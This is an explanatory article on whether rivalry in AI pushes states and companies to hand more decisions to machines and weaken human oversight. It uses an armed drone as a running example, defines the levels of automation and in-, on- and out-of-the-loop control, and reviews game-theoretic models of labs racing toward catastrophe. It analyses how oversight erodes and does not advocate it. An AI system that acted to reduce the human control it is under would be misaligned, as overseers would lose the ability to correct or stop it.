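# Competition in AI and the pressure toward automation and closer human-machine interaction

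## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph or writing a computer program. Governments want it for economic and military strength, and companies want it for profit. Commentators most often name the United States and China as the two rival states. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compete to build the most capable systems.

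Many people who follow this competition believe that it affects how much people leave to machines. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), argue that a race pressures decision-makers to hand too much authority to AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. In their account, the agents work faster than people do, so effective oversight suffers, and this is a reason to stop racing. Some military planners expect the same pressure but treat it as a reason to prepare. In April 2026 the US armed forces revised their targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the new text for a report that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The text includes a warning that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI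 "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

### Four links

The claim has four steps: rivals compete; their competition rewards speed, low cost, or the ability to act without a communications link; they respond by delegating more to machines or by connecting people more closely to them; and human oversight then weakens. Each step needs its own evidence, because any one could be false even if the others were true.

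The example throughout is a small armed drone that has to find vehicles in an area, identify them, choose one and strike it. In the simplest version, a pilot on the ground does all of this over a radio link while watching the drone's camera feed. Now suppose the army installs software that can do some of the pilot's work.

The first link holds only if each side's choices depend on the other's. Two armies that buy the same drone software in the same year may both be responding to a fall in the price of chips. Rivalry would be better shown if one army sped up its programme when it learned of the other's, and slowed down when the other did. The rival need not be ahead, or even trying to be. Arbel and Tokson point out that talk of a race can start one, since each country takes the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response. Evidence of rivalry therefore includes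 what each side believes about the other as well as what it spends.

The second link requires cases in which the side that is faster, cheaper or less reliant on communications wins something that its rival loses. Rivalry could reward other things. If armies gained most from accuracy, or if customers paid mainly for reliability, competition would favour careful testing and an attentive human operator. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the related point that, given the limits of AI at the time, people and machines together would make the best military decisions, while the machine's advantage over people was speed. The drone may supply a case that supports the link. An enemy can jam the radio link by drowning the signal in noise, and a drone that can finish its attack alone may then hit where a piloted one misses. But choosing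 a target a few seconds faster is worth nothing when the target is a bridge that planners picked a week ago.

The third link holds if competitive pressure causes a task to pass from a person to a machine, or causes a person to depend on a machine for a task they used to do unaided. Instead of automating, an army that loses drones to jamming could buy better radios, train more pilots, or send more drones and accept the losses. If rivals mostly chose those options, the chain would break at this link.

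Oversight, the subject of the fourth link, is the ability of a responsible person to understand, correct or stop a system in time to change what it does. Delegation does not reduce it by definition. A camera that focuses itself leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, set out three components of human control that can double as a test of whether it has weakened:

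- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that control over it is effective.

For the drone, an observer could measure how long the operator looks at each target, how often the operator rejects a wrong one, and whether an order to abort arrives in time. The comparison has to be with the same task before the change, because a tired pilot watching poor video also had imperfect information.

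Because the links depend on one another, the whole chain is less certain than any single link. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. The whole chain would then have about a 41% chance of holding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Even if the chain fails, oversight can still weaken for reasons unrelated to rivals.

### Races, arms races and modernisation

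Here, a race is a competition in which the reward depends partly on being ahead of rivals. A hospital that adopts software to read X-rays benefits whether or not the hospital across town does the same. But an army whose drones react in two seconds gains much more against an enemy that needs ten seconds than against one that also needs two. Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because a race has a finish line and AI development has none. This is a fair objection to the metaphor, but the incentive to be ahead can exist without a finish line.

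"Arms race" is a narrower term. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* takes its definition from a 1979 article by Michael D. Wallace. In that definition, two or more nations increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their military rivalry and not for domestic reasons. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds, and some set none, but most definitions include a rapid rise above normal levels.

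On Wallace's account, a state that replaces old equipment with new at the usual pace is engaged in ordinary modernisation, not an arms race, even if it has a particular opponent in mind. Whether present competition in military AI amounts to an arms race is disputed. In an interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre preferred to call it an "adoption competition".

The four-link claim does not depend on the answer, because two states could spend modestly and still push each other toward faster and less supervised weapons. In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applies this idea to automation, where one side's faster reactions make the other less secure, so the other automates to keep up. The article compares this to the "arms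 races" of biology, in which predator and prey both become faster over generations and neither gains on the other.

Military terms describe companies poorly. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that the leading AI firms pursue profit and do not build weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. For these firms, the second link would have to depend on customers and investors. For instance, a firm would have to lose business because it spent another three months testing a product.

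### Levels of automation

Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person used to do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. Many researchers still use this scheme.

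| Stage | The drone's task | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding | The pilot steers the camera | Software searches the area and tracks what moves |
| Analysing it | Identifying | The pilot judges whether a shape is a tank or a tractor | Software labels the shape |
| Deciding | Choosing | The pilot picks the target | Software ranks the targets and picks one |
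| Acting | Striking | The pilot flies the drone into the target | Software flies the last stretch |

For the deciding stage, the paper adopted a ten-level scale that Sheridan had devised earlier with William Verplank. At level one the person gets no help. At level two the machine lists the options, at level three it narrows them to a few, and at level four it recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto. At levels seven to nine the machine acts first. It always tells the person afterwards at level seven, only on request at level eight, and only if it determines that it should at level nine. At level ten it acts without reference to the person.

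Military writers divide the same sequence into more stages and call it a kill chain. CNAS (2021), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, lists functions such as tracking targets, drawing an operator's attention to them, ranking them, timing the shot and providing terminal guidance, which is software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. The stages need separating because automation can be high at one and low at another. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that could pursue a selected target after losing its connection, although a person largely piloted it up to the final dive.

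Autonomy is how far a system can choose and act without a person's input once someone has started it. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* separates three things the word can refer to: the command relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it takes over. These vary independently, so an autonomous machine need not be intelligent, though people often take the word to imply that it is. A land mine, for example, is very simple, but it explodes without anyone's approval. To avoid this confusion, INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, asks anyone who calls a system autonomous to state which of its functions are autonomous and within what limits.

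### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) explains that with a person in the loop, the machine does part of the work, then stops and waits for approval. With a person on the loop, the machine does not wait, but the person can watch and intervene. With a person out of the loop, no one is involved once the system is running.

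With an operator in the loop, a drone circles over a tank and attacks only when someone presses a button. With an operator on the loop, it announces its target and attacks unless someone stops it. With the operator out of the loop, someone launches it toward a patch of forest and the software selects what to hit there. These correspond roughly to levels five, six and ten of the scale.

The same hardware can be used with different levels of human control. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each attack, which would put the operator in the loop. An army could move the operator from in the loop to on the loop by changing its procedures, with no new engineering. What a weapon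 can do is therefore weak evidence of how soldiers use it.

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for the US Congress, reports that states have no agreed definition. The best-known definition comes from a Pentagon directive. The Congressional Research Service equates the directive's concept with "human out of the loop". But the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) also covers weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so long as they need no further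 input to attack. On that reading, such a drone with a person "on the loop" is also an autonomous weapon, as it is under the general definition above.

Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now search for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator or the software has chosen what they hit.

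Weapons with such functions also predate the present competition in AI. The Israeli Harpy, which could detect and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, arguably met the American definition. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), surveyed five classes of existing weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions: air defences, systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire, robotic sentries, guided munitions, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears.

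### Closer interaction

More automation can mean that people do less. Closer human-machine interaction means that people do their part through a machine or together with one. Either can happen without the other. For example, the Harpy drone was highly automated and needed almost no human involvement after launch, while a pilot who flies a drone with a camera feed and a joystick interacts closely with a machine that makes no decisions.

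They can also occur together. Suppose that software now watches the video from forty drones and marks on a screen the few vehicles it classes as rocket launchers. An officer examines each mark and approves or rejects it. This software is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks options for a person to accept or reject. The officer is in the loop for every strike but never sees the vehicles that the software passed over, and may know only what the screen shows about the marked ones. The software finds and identifies the targets, and the officer relies on that work when choosing which to strike. By Horowitz and Scharre's test, the officer makes a conscious decision but may lack the information to make it well. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as it has changed the officer's job here.

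One possible result is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. But the software may also catch a launcher that a tired analyst would have missed, and the officer may notice that the software has mislabelled a school bus. Human-machine teaming, in which people and machines share a task and adjust to each other as they work, is based on the hope that each will make up for the other's mistakes.

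Definitions that cover only the weapon miss this development. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system, regardless of what delivers the explosive. Military plans are moving in that direction. A Pentagon official quoted by NDTV described a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster while human judgement stays central to every targeting decision. Such a network could weaken or strengthen oversight even with a person in the loop everywhere, so the number of people in the loop is not enough to tell whether oversight has improved.

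### Other reasons to automate

Armies and companies also automate for reasons that would apply even if they had no rivals. Four of these reasons are serious enough that anyone offering evidence for the claim has to separate their effects from those of competition.

Cost is the most familiar reason to automate. If one operator can supervise ten drones, the army pays for fewer pilots, and a government would like that saving even without an enemy. Another reason is a shortage of people. An army may have money for pilots but be unable to recruit or train them, or it may collect more video than its analysts can watch. Automation can also protect soldiers. A drone that finishes its attack alone lets its operator shut down the radio and leave before the enemy traces the signal. Finally, the machine may perform better, for instance by hitting a moving vehicle more often than a human pilot does.

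In wartime these reasons overlap with competition. The army is short of pilots partly because the enemy is killing them, and a cheap drone matters more when the other side has thousands. To attribute automation to competition, a researcher has to show that the organisation would have automated less, later or with more checks if its rival had been weaker or slower. Official explanations are weak evidence of this. Arbel and Tokson suggest that AI companies can use a race as an excuse for neglecting safety, and a general who wants a new weapon has a similar reason to cite the enemy.

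The timing of automation and comparisons between organisations offer more evidence of its cause. If cost drives automation, it should spread as prices fall, in organisations with and without strong rivals. If performance drives it, people should hand over a task at about the time the machine becomes better at it. If competition drives it, rivals should sometimes adopt a machine that makes worse decisions than a person because it makes them sooner, which better performance would not explain. But a need for speed does not always come from a rival's automation. Ships already use automated defences against missiles because a missile leaves little time to react, and that would be so even if the side that fired it had automated nothing.

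## Formal models of when competition lowers safety

Game theory can separate the effect of rivalry from other reasons to automate, because a modeller can add a rival or make winning more valuable while holding everything else fixed. Modellers predict that the players will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best for itself given what the others choose. A model can show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but not that real companies or armies meet them.

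In most of the models below, companies or states race to build a very powerful AI and choose how much safety to give up for speed.

### A race between teams of different ability

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

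A team receives a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this assumes a disaster hurts all firms equally. If a rival builds a working AI, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

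Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's safety s, its lead in capability over the second team Δ, and the enmity e. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. It would then win, but its expected payoff would be less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, it receives s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

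s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so it chooses a safety of Δ/e, capped at 1. The paper gives the same formula, on the grounds that the second team's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk.

The danger is greatest when the two best teams are close together and dislike each other. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing. It values a rival's success half as much as its own, so a 20% chance of succeeding itself is worth no more to it than a 40% chance that the leader succeeds. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could be completely safe.

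Armstrong and his co-authors then ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill decides the race more than risk-taking does. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
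|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are safest in every case when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is nearly level with a rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, and an ignorant team can't tell when it is in that position. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this ignorance was close to the truth, since researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. They claim more broadly in the abstract that the danger rises the more teams know about each other, but they acknowledge an exception in the body of the paper, which appears in the last row of the table. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

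Adding teams raises the danger when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the formulas give a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3% for five.

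### A race over many rounds

Teams in Armstrong's model choose once, whereas *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds and lets players choose SAFE or UNSAFE in each. Choosing SAFE lowers a player's payoff for that round. UNSAFE players avoid this loss and move faster, but they risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Players receive a small benefit for finishing each round first and a very large prize for finishing the race. A simple form of regulation catches UNSAFE players with some probability and takes away their benefit for that round.

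The simulated population has 100 players. Some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

In a short race the final prize outweighs everything else. Two UNSAFE players who move s times as fast as SAFE players reach the prize in 1/s of the time, but they keep it only if they avoid a setback, which has probability p. Both players do better by being safe when s(1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. If s is 1.5, UNSAFE players take two thirds of the time and the threshold is 33%.

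Safe behaviour needs a higher p than that to spread. A SAFE player shares the prize with another SAFE player and gets nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE player that avoids a setback takes the whole prize from a SAFE opponent and half of it from an UNSAFE one. Across the two kinds of opponent, the UNSAFE player's total share is three times the SAFE player's. Safe behaviour therefore takes over only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% at a speed of 1.5. The strategy of copying one's opponent does not change this threshold.

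Whether regulation helps depends on where the risk falls:

- Below 33%, the players are better off taking the risk. A rule that forces them to be safe costs them more than it saves.
- Between 33% and 78%, all of them would do better if all were safe, but imitation pushes them toward UNSAFE. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78%, players choose SAFE anyway, so regulation has no effect.

In a very long race, the prize is too distant to matter much, and the benefits of each round count for more. Safe strategies then win at levels of risk where UNSAFE would dominate a short race. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which players are too cautious and would gain from being encouraged to take risks.

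These results define "harm" narrowly, because welfare in the model is the players' average payoff and excludes any harm an accident does to bystanders. A regulator who also cared about the public would want to step in at lower risks. In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the player that took the risk, although the researchers report that the results hold when all the racers share it. The type of regulation matters too. The chance of being caught does not appear in either threshold for the short race, because a player who is caught loses only one round's benefit, which is trivial next to the prize.

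### Putting months on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) assigns dates and probabilities to a race between three AI labs. The race covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when its models become dangerous.

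| Arrangement | Share of computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
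| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their combined expected payoff. That payoff excludes what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

Gan attributes the difference between 18 and 69 months to two forces. The "contest" is the competition for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives before the others. A lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. But if all the labs arrived a year earlier, their odds would not change, so the industry gains nothing from the contest. The "hazard externality" is the danger a lab creates but does not count. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, yet each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.

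Gan measures the two forces by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, the total danger over the takeoff period. A racing lab requires about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from the ordinary preference for money now over money later, 0.5 from the hazard externality, and 7.5 from the contest.

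The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk is less clear, because it depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The average is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the three figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%, which makes the hazard externality the larger force on average.

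These numbers are not estimates of what real labs will do. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then adjusted the value of a head start until the labs in the model chose to do so. The model therefore takes the 18 months as an input and produces the 69 months. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of a head start makes the labs choose 50%.

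In Gan's model, open publication surprisingly slows labs to the pace of the common rule, provided that every lab publishes every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because each lab's research moves the whole industry forward, and a lab that speeds up brings the shared danger and the shared benefit closer in the same proportion. Real publication would fall short of this. A delay of a few months gives the publishing lab a head start, labs would keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

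If one lab alone cuts its research share to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. The other two labs still compete with each other for the prize, and each still ignores most of the danger it creates. A promise by all three to slow down would not last, because at the slower pace each would gain by breaking it.

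Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each lab remains free to choose its research share. Audits could still reduce risk substantially by making labs put more effort into safety. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be larger if racing labs did not respond to the extra safety by moving faster. If a common rule also limited speed, the chance would fall to 4%. The model covers the Accord's effect on speed but not how well the audits would work.

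### Whether danger makes racers stop

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a terrible risk may not stop a race by itself. In the paper, which first appeared in December 2025, Tan considers two players who each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both.

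Suppose that deployment has a 50% chance of success, in which the first player to deploy gains 10, and a 50% chance of disaster, in which each player loses 100. Deploying first is worth −45 on average (half of 10, minus half of 100), and waiting while the other player deploys is worth −50. Each player therefore prefers to deploy, even though it expects to lose by doing so. If each player would lose 200 in a disaster instead, the figures become −95 and −100. The difference is still 5, because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever player deploys. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because the expected loss rises while the advantage of deploying over waiting stays the same.

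Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When an industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can reduce the risk because they spend some of the extra on safety.

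The size of the disaster cancels out in Tan's model because the rival deploys whatever the other player does. If waiting made the rival wait too, it would lower the chance of disaster, and the disaster's size would matter. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race begins. There, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from failure is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make whoever deploys unsafely liable for twice the loss a disaster causes a single player, since two players suffer it. The other is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profit.

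*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models a race in which danger does restrain the racers. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, between zero and full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate between those extremes. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen that ends both firms' profits. Each firm can see the other's progress and respond to it.

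Suppose that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 from its own progress at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 from its rival's. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety research, each gives up 0.5 of profit growth (half of 2 minus 1). A firm that slows down alone gives up 1 (half of 2). Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the "effective hazard", a single number that sums up the danger of racing from the point where capability and safety are level:

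- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot sustain a slower pace.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm would rather that both slowed down, but either may race because it expects the other to.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is. A firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

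Faster safety research favours pacing because firms that pace then give up less growth. A firm whose capability is already far ahead of safety may keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because safety would take too long to catch up.

The result also depends on how soon a firm can tell that its rival has broken an agreement. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out. At low levels of danger, firms don't slow down no matter how open they are. At intermediate levels, they can keep pacing themselves only if the delay in finding out is short, and at high levels they can do so despite the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten it.

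An earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), makes stopping permanent and assumes that the danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If firms learn this slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops has no reason to stop first. At moderate levels of trust, better detection can even do harm, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first, and the rival may do the same.

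These results differ from Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous because they involve a different kind of information. Armstrong's teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, with no chance to respond. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what their rivals do and can respond, so a firm that sees a rival slow down has a reason to slow down too.

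The models also differ on how much one company can do alone. In the UChicago News article, the researchers expect competitors to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously. In Gan's model, rivals also respond, but only partially, and how much depends on the size of the prize relative to the rest of a lab's value. A company considering unilateral restraint would need to know which model is closer to its own market, but neither is based on data about how companies have responded.

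### Where delegation would fit

All of these models describe a trade-off between safety and speed, but none includes a choice about how much a machine decides by itself. A slower company can still delegate more to machines than a faster one. For example, it could spend a year testing an AI agent and then let it run a warehouse with no supervision, while the faster company rushes out a chatbot that only makes suggestions.

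Applying the models to automation therefore requires an extra argument, that delegating a task both speeds up the work and makes a serious failure more likely. In the game of Han and colleagues, having an officer approve each target that software marks on a screen could count as SAFE, and removing that approval as UNSAFE. If approval takes up a third of the time between finding a target and striking it, removing the approval makes the army 1.5 times as fast, the speed in the example above. But the model also requires an estimate of how much the removal increases risk. If the officer catches many of the software's mistakes, the increase could be large. If the officer approves almost everything, removing the approval would add speed and change the risk very little. And if the software identifies vehicles better than a tired pilot, handing it that task could be the SAFE choice.

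Competition can also reward reliability. Armstrong's result depends on subtracting safety from a team's score. If precautions raised the score instead, taking more of them would improve both a team's chance of winning and its chance of success, so every team would choose complete safety. This could happen when customers can see the failures. An AI agent that pays the wrong suppliers will lose its contract to a slower but more accurate one. Similarly, an army whose software wastes fewer drones on decoys may win even if its drones are slower. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong's paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that teams might have to be safe in some respects for their AI to work in the real world at all. Gan's model leaves this out, since a lab's earnings from customers during the takeoff period do not affect its payoff.

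The argument from reliability is strongest for frequent, visible mistakes, because buyers can compare products on those and switch suppliers. Buyers have much less evidence about rare failures, including the catastrophes in these models. A customer who has watched an agent handle a thousand invoices correctly has learned little about an error that occurs once in a million invoices.

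## Why rivals may hand decisions to machines

The race models explain why rivals might neglect safety, but not why they would let a machine decide. Strategists have offered four main reasons. A threat may arrive too fast for a person to respond. Each side may fear that the other will delegate first. Organisations that keep slow human steps may lose to those that drop them. And a state with a vulnerable nuclear arsenal may want to be sure of retaliating even if an attack kills its leaders.

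### When there is no time to ask

The argument from time has two premises: some attacks arrive faster than a person can assess them, and a late defence is useless. If both are true, the defender must either let a machine fire without human approval or be hit.

A ship's radar cannot detect objects past the horizon, so an attacking missile flying just above the waves may first appear about 25 km away. At 300 metres per second it arrives in 83 seconds, and at 900 metres per second in 28. If, for illustration, the radar needs 10 seconds to establish that the object is a missile, and the ship must fire at least 10 seconds before impact to destroy it at a safe distance, the crew has 63 seconds to decide at the slower speed and 8 at the faster.

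| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sight to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Time left for human decisions | 63 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Shots one officer can approve at 15 seconds each | 4 | 0 |
| Shots one officer can approve at 5 seconds each | 12 | 1 |

An officer who takes 15 seconds per decision can approve every shot against four slow missiles that appear together, but not against five. A single fast missile leaves no time for approval. A second officer would double the number of slow missiles the ship could handle but would not help with the fast one. Earlier detection would help, because the officer would have exactly 15 seconds if an aircraft spotted the fast missile at 31.5 km. Automation is therefore one of several solutions, although an enemy can defeat the others by firing more or faster missiles.

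Navies accepted this argument decades ago. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. The crew of an American warship can switch on a mode in which the system detects and shoots down incoming threats by itself, so people make one decision in advance instead of one for each shot. Crews have rarely used such modes in combat, so there is little evidence of how well they work there.

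Requiring a person to approve a machine's decision does not guarantee a real check on it. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, report that people had the final say over firing both times but trusted incorrect signals from the automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

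The argument is weaker for attack than for defence. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) points out that existing automated defences fire at inanimate targets, within tight limits and in fairly predictable surroundings. An autonomous weapon used for attack would have to choose among vehicles, buildings and people in places its designers had never seen. An attacker also usually chooses when to strike. If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach its target and an officer takes two minutes to approve the attack, removing the approval saves only 9% of the total time. The army could save the same two minutes by launching the drone 10% closer to the target.

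Attackers have limited time to hit some targets. A truck carrying a missile, for example, may drive away before anyone approves a strike on it. But a faster decision shortens only one part of the delay. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that the attacker must also pass the truck's location to a strike force and wait for its weapons to arrive, and the truck can move during that time too.

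Speed matters most in an attack when the two sides' machines are already within range of each other. Altmann and Sauer describe two drone swarms so close that each has a fraction of a second to react to the other. A swarm that waited for its operator might not survive. The other side's drones create that deadline, so the case for letting machines decide depends on which decisions the rival has already handed to its own.

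### Delegating before the rival does

According to the security-dilemma argument, an army that waits for human approval will lose to one that does not, and no army can be sure its rival will wait. Each side therefore delegates decisions to machines, even if both would prefer that neither did.

According to Altmann and Sauer, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, and would delegate only in areas such as cyber warfare, where events move faster than humans can react. But he conceded that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Work also asked, in a remark Scharre quoted to Rodriguez, how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

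An army's choice then depends on what it expects of its rival, and even a fairly small suspicion that the rival will delegate can be enough to make delegating the better choice. Imagine an army that loses 10 if only its rival delegates, 4 if both delegate, 1 if it alone delegates, and nothing if both wait for approval. This army would wait if it were certain that the rival would too, because it would lose more from accidents than it would gain from speed. But if p is the chance that the rival delegates, the army loses 10p on average by waiting and 1 + 3p by delegating, so delegating is better once p is above one in seven, or about 14%.

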